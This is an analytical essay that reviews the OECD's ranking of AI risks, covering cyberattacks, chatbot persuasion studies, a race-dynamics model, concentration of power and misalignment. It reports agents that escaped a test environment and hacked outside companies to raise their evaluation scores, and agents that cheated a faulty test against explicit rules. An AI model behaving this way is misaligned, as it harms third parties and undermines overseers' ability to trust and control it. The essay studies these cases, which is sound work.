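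Three weeks later the NCSC had changed its message, saying it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agent software that security professionals had developed to test their clients' defences. They ran it on cheap open models or on commercial models through illegally resold access. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

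The two November statements can both be true. Criminals may have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, which would make AI-assisted attacks rise much faster than attacks overall. Or the total may have started rising too recently for officials to see it by the beginning of the month. The reported warning includes no count of incidents, so the size of the rise is unclear.

The NCSC also said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them only what a typical attacker could already get. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and were cheap to run in large numbers. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC expects that future tools may be stealthier. Ordinary precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

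The NCSC's account closely matches the OECD's mechanism, in which less skilled people can do more. The worst harm the OECD feared is still a forecast, and none of the documented cases above involved a blackout or a poisoned water supply. In November 2026, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

### Does AI help defenders just as much?

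If AI helps everybody find software flaws, defenders could in principle find and fix them first, and they have made progress. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI system identified 77% of the known flaws in a set of real software, according to the security company SOCRadar. By autumn 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in its core in one month, as Martin reported.

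Optimists argue that a program has a limited number of serious flaws. If its makers remove them faster than they add new ones, attackers will eventually run short of flaws to exploit. AI would then make software safer in the long run, even if the first years were rough.

But a fix protects only the people who install it. The update also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can help them work out how to exploit it on machines without the update. A hospital with old equipment may need months to test and install an update, and some devices never receive one.

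David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to favour attackers for now. Martin recounts that Chismon started from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. Defenders need budgets and permission, and must keep the business running. If an attacker's AI crashes a server by mistake, the attacker loses little, but a company whose defensive AI does the same may halt its own production. Defensive systems that act without human approval were not yet mature enough to rely on.

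The NCSC's advice to maintain basic security is therefore sensible but not very reassuring. Organisations have had the same advice for decades, and many have not followed it, a failure that AI makes more harmful.

### Cheaper fakes

The second risk on the list, manipulation and disinformation, depends on AI-made content that people can no longer tell from real content. The OECD also warned that campaigners might later fabricate whole online communities or false histories, and that the resulting loss of trust could divide societies further.

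The argument about manipulation combines three claims that need different evidence: that AI makes false content cheaper to produce, that it persuades people better, and that it changes elections or public trust. The OECD's 2024 chapter has decent support for the first. It cites research in which readers struggled to tell AI-written text from human writing, and a study that found no reliable way to detect AI content, even with watermarks. For mass persuasion, it cites a 2018 collection of expert opinions, which records what people expected rather than measured effects.

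Later work confirms the first claim. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a website with links to Russia that began using AI to rewrite news articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as its earlier ones.

Cheap fakes have caused the clearest harm through fraud, which the assessment counts as part of the second risk. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about 25 million US dollars after a video call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. Fraud is easier than swinging an election because a fraudster only has to deceive one person once, rather than influence thousands of people who also hear from friends, journalists and the other side.

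### Better persuasion

The second claim had little experimental support when the experts answered the survey, but it now has a good deal. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online against either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. With those details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the pairings where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant.

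*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, conducted by the AI Security Institute and university researchers. Its three experiments involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot with people who had not. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month later, roughly 40% of the effect of a conversation remained.

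Personal details and larger models made little difference to persuasion, though many people had feared they would. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The best method was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

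The two studies disagree about personalisation, and the second deserves more weight because it is much larger and covers more models. Its result is reassuring because a propagandist gains little from having data on each voter, but it is also worrying because a small group with an open model could do the extra training.

Voters' opinions of real candidates are harder to shift than their opinions on single issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect earlier studies had measured for political advertisements.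 In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

These people had all agreed to take part in a study, and they read what the chatbot wrote. Voters are less likely to do that. If 1% of an electorate had such a conversation and moved by 4 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.04 points. An even smaller shift might decide a close election, but the campaign would have to reach the right people without its opponents doing the same.

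### Changed elections?

The third claim has the weakest support. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that half of the cases they examined from elections around the world had no deceptive purpose. Some candidates, for example, used AI to translate their own speeches. People who did intend to deceive could usually have made something similar cheaply without AI, by relabelling an old photograph or hiring an impersonator.

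A few cases were plainly malicious. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Biden won easily, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. It would be hard to establish how many people stayed home because of the calls.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that the danger is overstated. The internet already contains far more false content than anybody can read, they say, so adding more changes little. Most people see very little of it, and those who see a lot generally seek it out because it fits what they already believe. Better-looking fakes would make little difference because crude ones already satisfy that demand. According to PPC Land, the assessment acknowledges this dispute but treats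 the possible consequences as serious enough to justify prevention.

The argument about supply is convincing for fake articles and images, but less so for chatbots, which the three researchers could not yet judge from experiments on this scale. A chatbot answers the user's own objections, and the user chooses to consult it. People already use chatbots for politics. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 people in Britain and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot for political information in the week before the 2024 election.

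In randomised trials with 2,858 people in the same study, however, talking to a chatbot slightly improved political knowledge, as much as searching the web did. A popular chatbot could instead mislead voters if a developer or a government trained it to persuade.

Trust might also suffer even if nobody believes a fake, because once people know that AI can forge recordings, a politician can dismiss a genuine one. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence against them was a written report, but generally not when it was a video. So people still tended to trust video, but the researchers collected their data before convincing AI video became common.

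Later evidence supports ranking cyberattacks first much better than it supports ranking manipulation second. AI lowered the skill and cost of cyberattacks, as the OECD expected, and by late 2026 a model could do for $168 what no model had managed in the spring. The case for ranking manipulation second would be stronger if the item had been about fraud or chatbots trained to persuade. The OECD's case centred on harm to democracy. Experiments show a plausible way for AI to cause that harm, but nobody has yet shown that AI decided an election.

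## Why did race dynamics and concentration of power reach the top five?

Race dynamics came third and concentration of power fifth. Both are dangerous because they make other harms more likely, although neither hurts anybody directly. Companies that hurry a model to market test it less, so faulty systems reach hospitals and power grids. A country that buys all its AI from two foreign suppliers may do well out of it for years. But when thousands of organisations build on the same few models, they share the same weaknesses, as the OECD noted in its *Digital Economy Outlook* chapter, so one security flaw can affect them all at once.

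Double counting probably raised the scores of both race dynamics and concentration of power. Suppose misuse, misalignment and accidents would each cause 100 units of expected harm without a race, and racing adds 20 units to each. An expert who attributes all the added harm to the race would assign it 60 units, half the new total of 120 for each direct harm. But those 60 units are also included in the totals for misuse, misalignment and accidents, so the list counts them twice.

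The survey was about what governments should focus on, which also favoured these two risks. A software company can fix its own product, but it cannot end a race alone and doesn't want to break up a market it dominates. After the September 2023 meeting, the OECD recorded "particular convergence" in the results on controlling dangerous models while limiting concentrations of power. Members also seemed to agree that a full ban on advanced AI would do damage and that more controlled release might help.

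The ten policy priorities also suggest that the experts saw a role for governments in addressing race dynamics and concentration of power. These are the only two of the ten risks whose headings reappear almost word for word among the priorities, in fifth and ninth place.

### Why a race could make AI less safe

The OECD feared that competition would lead to too little testing, and that harmful systems could then spread if nobody oversaw them. The company that releases first gets the customers, but if something goes wrong, much of the harm falls on other people. A more careful competitor loses business and may have to lower its standards to survive.

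The OECD's argument about competition applies when customers cannot see how much testing a company has skipped, or when the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Both are common in AI. A business customer can easily measure how well a model writes code, but has no good way to check how it would behave if a criminal got hold of it. Airlines also compete fiercely, but skimping on maintenance is bad for their business because passengers hear about crashes and regulators can ground aircraft.

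One of the OECD's undesirable futures is an international AI race, which would also prevent countries from agreeing on the shared rules needed to remedy it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a mathematical model. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability, *c*, and chooses how much safety, *s*, to keep. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

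| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| *c* | A team's capability, drawn at random | 0 to *μ* |
| *μ* | The highest possible capability. When it is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little | Above 0 |
| *s* | The safety a team keeps | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

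The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both keep safety at 0.8, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, because its AI avoids disaster 80% of the time, so the extra percentage point is worth about 0.008. The team also faces a slightly higher risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which loses it 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team is better off cutting safety.

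The other team can make the same calculation, and so both keep cutting. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the cost of a further cut are both 0.005. Economists call such a point a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone. The general result is

risk of disaster = 1 − *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

as long as *μ* is smaller than *e* × *n*. Otherwise every team keeps complete safety and the risk is zero. For the two teams above, the risk is 1 − 1/(1 × 2) = 50%.

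| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | *μ* | Safety kept | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose has little to fear from making its own victory riskier. Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer because they mind losing to a rival less. The three researchers suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

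They were also surprised to find that information increases the danger. If the two teams in the first row know their own capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, and it is also 67% if they know each other's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival close behind also takes risks.

### What the model leaves out

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real AI companies, and Armstrong and colleagues assumed that skipping precautions makes a disaster more likely. They also acknowledged that, unlike in their model, teams may dislike some rivals more than others, have only a vague idea of each other's abilities, and adjust their precautions gradually instead of settling at once on the equilibrium.

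A bigger gap, given what has happened since, is that the model assumes a single finishing line and lets only the winner's AI cause harm. Real companies release one AI system after another, and something can go wrong at a laboratory that is behind, or before a release. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

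The model also treats every increase in safety as a loss of speed. One reader, in the LessWrong forum discussion *AI arms race*, objected that developers may need some kinds of safety to make a system work in the real world. That is true of reliability, since customers won't pay for an agent that deletes their files, but less true of protection against misuse, which mostly benefits other people. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

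Still, in the model, a race can become dangerous even if every team fears disaster and nobody is reckless or mistaken. Better intentions would therefore not be enough unless they included caring less about who wins.

### The race in 2026

By 2026, people at the leading AI companies were describing the race in much the same way. On 28 July, employees of those companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI itself carries out. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed too. By early August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reported 1,324 signatures. The signatories included OpenAI's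 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted governments to prepare a way of slowing down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown. They said "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down.

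If that description is right, companies will break their promises to slow down because each gains by doing so, and they would need some way to catch and punish cheating. But each company might gladly slow down if it could be sure the others would, in which case reliable inspection might be enough. The proposals that followed include policies of both kinds.

In early September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

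1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

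Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

Voluntary agreement did not produce binding rules. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace development at the frontier. Under the plan, as described in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

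Such a wait would weaken the incentive to cut corners in the race model. Suppose a company could get 30 days ahead by skipping its safety tests. If it has to wait 60 days anyway, it can run the tests during the wait without losing time. In the model, this has the same effect as raising *μ*, which reduces the advantage of cutting corners.

Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI.

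The extent of this support is debatable. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The leading companies clearly favour some sort of limit, but supporting a limit in general is easier than accepting a particular law. Eleven weeks after the September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

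Some evidence also suggests that companies can slow down alone. Anthropic recently postponed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, and OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped. These delays were short, and OpenAI's followed an embarrassing accident, but a company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not have made them. The pressure to race is real, but companies can apparently still make some sacrifices.

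This evidence supports the third place on the OECD's list fairly well. Staff and executives have an interest in how powerful and responsible their companies look, which makes their statements somewhat less reliable. But more than a thousand employees are unlikely to have blamed competition if they felt free to take as long as they liked. There is still no measurement of how much the race has reduced testing.

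### Market power, dependence and political power

The OECD's fifth risk combines three kinds of power that can exist separately. *Market power* lets a company raise its prices or dictate terms because its customers have no alternative. *Dependence between countries* means one country's hospitals, banks or army rely on AI that another country can withhold. *Political power* is the ability to govern people or to influence those who do.

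A company, such as a dominant maker of accounting software, can have market power without political ambitions. A country may depend on foreign AI even if ten foreign companies compete for its business, because one government could stop all ten from exporting. A ruler who wants to monitor the population needs only a good enough model and the police to act on what it finds, without owning a leading AI company.

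The OECD mentioned market power, dependence and political danger. It based the first two on a few companies' lead in research and in the computing capacity, or "compute", needed to train the most advanced models. When the experts voted, there was already good evidence for those two, while the political danger was mostly a warning about the future.

Compute matters so much because it can't be copied the way an idea or a computer program can. Training needs large numbers of specialised chips, and the OECD called their supply chain highly concentrated in its chapter. According to the OECD, members of the Expert Group said in June 2024 that those who control access to compute have an outsized influence on the direction of the technology. One noted that some regions have tremendous computing resources and others practically none. Members also linked a narrower focus on products to the move of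 AI research from universities to companies.

Investment was similarly concentrated. The United States accounted for more than two-thirds of global private investment in software and computer services in 2022. In 2023, investors worldwide put $17.8 billion into start-ups working on generative AI, which produces text or images. The OECD attributed most of that year's rise to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. If the $17.8 billion includes all of Microsoft's investment, that deal made up 56% of the world total.

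The United States was less dominant in research. China had published more AI research than the United States or the European Union since mid-2019, and seven of the ten institutions that published most in 2023 were Chinese. It was therefore fair to describe the field as concentrated in "a few countries" rather than one.

In 2026 a handful of companies still led AI development. In September the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceX, all American or American-owned, backed a slower pace. That four executives could plausibly offer to slow all frontier development suggests how few companies are doing it.

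### What downloadable models change

Competitors weaken the leaders' position by giving away models that are nearly as good. In 2024 the OECD suggested that freely available models such as Meta's LLaMA 2 might prevent a few companies from taking most of the market, but warned that these models had weak or missing safeguards against misuse. By 2026 many of the strongest freely available models came from China, and Axios reported that they were closing the gap with the leading American models.

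That gap had become small. The British AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. That is a short lead for companies that spend enormous sums to stay in front, although it may be longer in other kinds of work.

| Kind of power | What a downloadable model changes | What stays the same |
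|---|---|---|
| Market power | Customers can leave an expensive supplier | The very best models may still have no substitute |
| Dependence between countries | Nobody can take back a model that a country has already downloaded | Running it takes chips, and improvements come from abroad |
| Political power | Citizens and opposition groups can use advanced AI too | So can an authoritarian government, which usually has more computers |

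Downloadable models do a lot to reduce market power and help somewhat with dependence. A German manufacturer that replaces an American model with a Chinese one still has a foreign supplier, but it keeps its copy if relations break down. Downloadable models do much less to prevent the concentration of political power, the worst harm in the OECD's entry, because a government that can run a million copies of a model is more powerful than one that can run only a thousand.

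### Would slowing the race protect the leaders?

Race dynamics and concentration of power are hard to reduce at the same time. An agreement to slow down may protect the companies already ahead, while policies that help new competitors may speed up the race. The OECD's experts wanted both to control dangerous models and to limit concentrations of power, but there is no explanation in the published records of how they would have balanced these goals.

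David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as saying that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models businesses use. Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If audits and risk assessments cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 40% for one with revenue of $50 million.

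Karpf (2026), a critic of big technology companies, raises a related worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objecting to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf agrees that competition can lower safety standards but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it. Amodei's September essay gives this worry some support because it presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead in AI.

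The best reply is that the rules can apply only to companies developing the most powerful models. A start-up that adapts an existing model for dentists would then pay nothing to comply. Amodei also rejects two favours that an industry trying to capture its regulator would normally want. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal law, and that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits.

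The 60-to-90-day wait is also an odd choice for a company trying to protect its lead. It hurts whoever has the newest model most, because competitors can use the time to catch up. The charge of regulatory capture fits the auditing requirements better than the speed limit.

But exempting small developers creates a gap. AI safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note, have long warned that users can customise downloadable models until few safeguards remain. A law that exempts such models misses part of the danger, but covering them makes Sacks's objection about costs much stronger. A rule based on a model's capabilities rather than its developer's size would at least target the dangerous models, though it would still be a heavy burden for a small company whose model crossed the threshold.

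Competition law presents a similar difficulty. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination is "legally challenging", presumably because rivals who agree to hold back their products look like a cartel. A government could grant an exception for safety, but letting a public body set the pace would be safer, as Karpf's objection implies, because companies that meet to discuss release dates may also discuss matters unrelated to safety.

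### Would more competitors make the race worse?

In the simple version of the race model, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%, which is a reason to merge teams rather than add more. Competition from China has a similar effect in American politics, where companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

The followers are 4 to 7 months behind, so two waits of two to three months each could use up most of the lead if Chinese companies did not have to observe them. That is the worst case, because a company could do other useful work while it waited. Slowing the leaders would also slow the followers somewhat, because followers learn from leaders, sometimes by training on a stronger model's answers (distillation). According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and wants to preserve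 it with tighter controls on chip exports. Those controls may allow more time for safety, but they do so by deliberately deepening the dependence between countries that the OECD warned about.

The model assumes that enmity stays the same when more teams join, but supporters of open competition can reasonably reply that it may fall. If others can copy a breakthrough within months, coming second is less of a disaster, and companies have less reason to gamble on coming first. In the model, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1, because *e* × *n* is 2 in both cases. But enmity could also rise, because a short lead might make a company more desperate to defend it.

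More competitors can even reduce the risk in the version where each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a 3% risk for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks here, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. This reply is weaker in practice, since AI companies publish test scores and roughly know their rivals' capabilities. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan might tell them even more. But nobody can enforce a limit without checking, and the three researchers admitted that secrecy makes trust harder.

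In the race model, the best outcome is that one team wins with complete safety. Someone worried about concentration of power may see that outcome as the start of the problem, because a single company or country then controls an extremely powerful and perfectly obedient system. The model doesn't include this harm, so it can't show how much concentration is worth accepting for a lower risk of disaster.

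Some policies avoid most of the conflict. The OECD proposes common international safety standards to address the race, and measures including fair competition, stronger regulators and technology available to all to address concentration. Standards that apply to every developer don't have to reduce the number of developers, as long as small ones can afford to comply. In the United States, a public body and the White House science office have proposed a National AI Research Resource to give researchers computing power, data and software. It would widen access to AI without adding another company to the race.

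In June 2024, the OECD recorded a suggestion from one member of the Expert Group that companies renting out compute might step in when they see warning signs in AI development, much as a bank suspends an account after a suspicious card payment. Concentration would make this practical, because there are few large providers to supervise. It would also give those providers the power to decide who may train an advanced model, so they would need supervision themselves.

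## Where did loss of human control and other catastrophic risks land?

Loss of control is not one of the ten priority risks. Some of the OECD's experts thought it was among the most important risks, but the headings don't show this. The closest priority risk is the fourth, misaligned objectives, which the OECD says in its summary could have "possible catastrophic consequences" as AI becomes more autonomous. DataGuidance paraphrases this risk as unexpected harms from AI that does not match the preferences of the people it affects. The paper's abstract mentions neither misalignment nor loss of control.

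Misalignment, ranked fourth, is a possible cause of loss of control rather than the loss itself. A misaligned system leads to loss of control only if it is capable enough to get around the people in charge of it or fast enough to act before they notice.

### How a badly stated objective causes harm

In the OECD's hiring example, a company wants to hire people who will do the job well, but nobody can write that goal as a formula. So its developers train the software on past hiring decisions, which in effect teaches it to pick applicants like the ones managers picked before.

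Most software faults shrink as the technology improves, but a more capable system would not fix this one. It could make it worse, because it would copy the managers more accurately, including their prejudice.

Reward hacking is a little different because the system finds a way to score well that its designers never thought of. Suppose the company rewards the software for every recruit who stays at least a year. The software might learn to favour applicants who live far from any other employer, since they rarely leave. Staff retention would then improve without the company hiring better people.

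Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, showed mathematically that a slightly wrong objective can do great harm. In their model, a person cares about several things but gives the system an objective that covers only some of them. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, notes that the person may have left the others out because they are hard to measure. Under fairly mild assumptions, a system that keeps optimising the incomplete objective eventually produces outcomes that are arbitrarily bad for the person.

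A hypothetical warehouse shows how this can happen. It has ten hours of staff time a day, and its manager wants both fast deliveries and safety checks. The real value of a day's work is the hours spent on deliveries multiplied by the hours spent on checks, but the AI planner that allocates the hours is scored only on deliveries.

| Hours on deliveries | Hours on safety checks | Idle hours | Planner's score | Real value |
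|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At first the planner uses idle hours, so the score and the real value rise together. Once the idle hours run out, more deliveries mean fewer safety checks, and the score keeps rising while the real value falls to zero. A weaker planner that stopped at six hours of deliveries would have been better for the manager than a strong one. Good early results are therefore poor evidence that an objective is right.

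Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that the person can fix this, at least in theory, by changing the objective at regular intervals. When the checks have dropped to two hours, for example, the manager can add them to the score. But the manager has to notice the problem, and the planner has to accept the new objective.

People can correct a misaligned system as long as they control it, but greater autonomy makes control harder to keep. An autonomous system does more between checks, so more harm can build up before anyone looks. Restrictions also tend to lower a system's score, so training that rewards only the score can favour behaviour that gets around them.

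### Why the experts were split

The Expert Group split over loss of control but gave the lack of robust alignment methods a high score. An expert who considers loss of control science fiction can still worry that without these methods, AI will produce biased hiring decisions and addictive social media feeds. Experts who expect a takeover also worry about the lack of methods, so both groups may have scored the alignment item highly, while only one did so for loss of control. If so, the alignment item's fourth place reflects agreement that the technical problem is real, but not on how severe the consequences could be.

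In the OECD's *Digital Economy Outlook* chapter, the sceptics cite the small number of peer-reviewed articles and the lack of suitable modelling techniques among their reasons. That was a reasonable complaint in 2023, but a shortage of studies doesn't show that a risk is small, and it is a better reason to fund research than to give the risk a low score.

The answer also depends on which experts are asked. In October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the OECD held a closed workshop as part of a project on existential risks. Its eleven outside experts included people from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. According to the OECD's summary (2023), they agreed that future AI could produce critical and potentially existential risks, and that governments should pay attention to them. The OECD noted that these experts focused on long-term risks and promised to seek broader input later.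 Given that focus, it is not surprising that they agreed when the larger and more mixed Expert Group did not.

The split was still there on the day the assessment came out. *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, published by the market research firm Emerj, whose founder attended that day's meeting, describes some participants as worried about losing control of advanced AI and most as hesitant to make it a near-term priority. This is one participant's impression, not a vote. At the same meeting, Bengio presented the draft international report on AI safety, which found that experts disagree about some AI risks mainly because they differ on how fast they expect capabilities to advance. If that also explains the split over loss of control, some experts gave it low scores in 2023 because they thought the risk was further off, and they should have changed their minds as AI improved faster than they expected.

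Other members disagreed about what the group should focus on. In September 2023, one expert wanted to put debates about governance and AI's broad effects on society ahead of narrower safety questions, partly because countries in the Global South have different needs. The OECD recorded that another expert agreed governance was the final goal but thought safety work would strengthen governments' ability to regulate. The second expert has a point, since a regulator can't enforce much if it can't tell whether a model is safe.

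### The dispute over AGI

The Expert Group argued about AGI throughout its June 2024 meeting. The co-chairs and the Secretariat had proposed that the group explain its disagreements to policymakers, using loss of control as the example.

The members who wanted separate work on AGI suggested scenarios about aligning it with human preferences and how people might struggle to keep control of it. Some members also thought that officials needed a fair account of the debate whether or not AGI was near, because AI companies had made AGI their stated mission and the press wrote about it constantly.

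Their opponents doubted the concept, but the OECD also recorded other objections. Several thought that AGI already got too much attention, both from people predicting doom and from people predicting utopia. One warned that people may have overestimated generative AI when it first appeared, and that narrower systems could still cause tremendous problems. Another proposed that the group look at the evidence for each risk it had identified and start with those that had the most empirical support and the largest impact.

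Ranking risks by evidence is sensible for harms that happen often but works badly for a harm that may happen only once, because the evidence arrives too late. Such a ranking can still include loss of control. Participants in the 2022 workshop pointed out that faults in narrow systems, such as reward hacking, are already small-scale versions of the problems AGI safety researchers worry about. Researchers can study these failures, and if they become more common or more serious as models improve, that is evidence about the larger risk.

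The objection that nobody can define AGI matters only if losing control requires AGI, which is how the OECD's chapter presents the theory. The workshop participants thought that narrow systems could pose critical risks too. Control also comes in degrees. For example, a company can lose control of a trading program for ten minutes and lose a great deal of money, even if the program uses only share prices.

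One member suggested a more useful way to think about the future, which the OECD recorded as "mediocre futures", where a few abilities advance dramatically while other weaknesses remain, such as language models' tendency to fabricate information. This describes 2026 fairly well. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, and governments have to deal with a system like that even if there is never an agreed definition of AGI.

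The member who warned against overestimating AI looks less correct today than in 2024, at least about AI's abilities. Doubts about the concept of AGI have held up better, since faster progress hasn't made the concept any clearer.

### Misaligned behaviour in 2026

The best recent evidence on reward hacking comes from experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which gave groups of AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

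Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16. Each team shared a file that listed the code every member had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round the file was empty, so agents couldn't copy each other, but those in teams still cheated far more often than agents working alone.

| Setting | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty file | 33% (133 of 408) |
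| Alone, with an empty file and the sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% (30 of 68) |

A further experiment traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, rather than to working in a team. The sentence stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave it to single agents, they cheated about as often as teams did. With only 68 cases, the true rate for single agents could plausibly be anywhere between 32% and 56%, so the experiment doesn't show that they cheat more than teams.

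The sentence described how somebody would measure the agents' work. It did not permit cheating, but it was enough to make many of them ignore an explicit rule. The instructions may have been confusing, and some agents may have taken the sentence as permission, which may explain part of the result. But instructions in real workplaces are often confusing too, and employers will want agents that ask when two instructions conflict.

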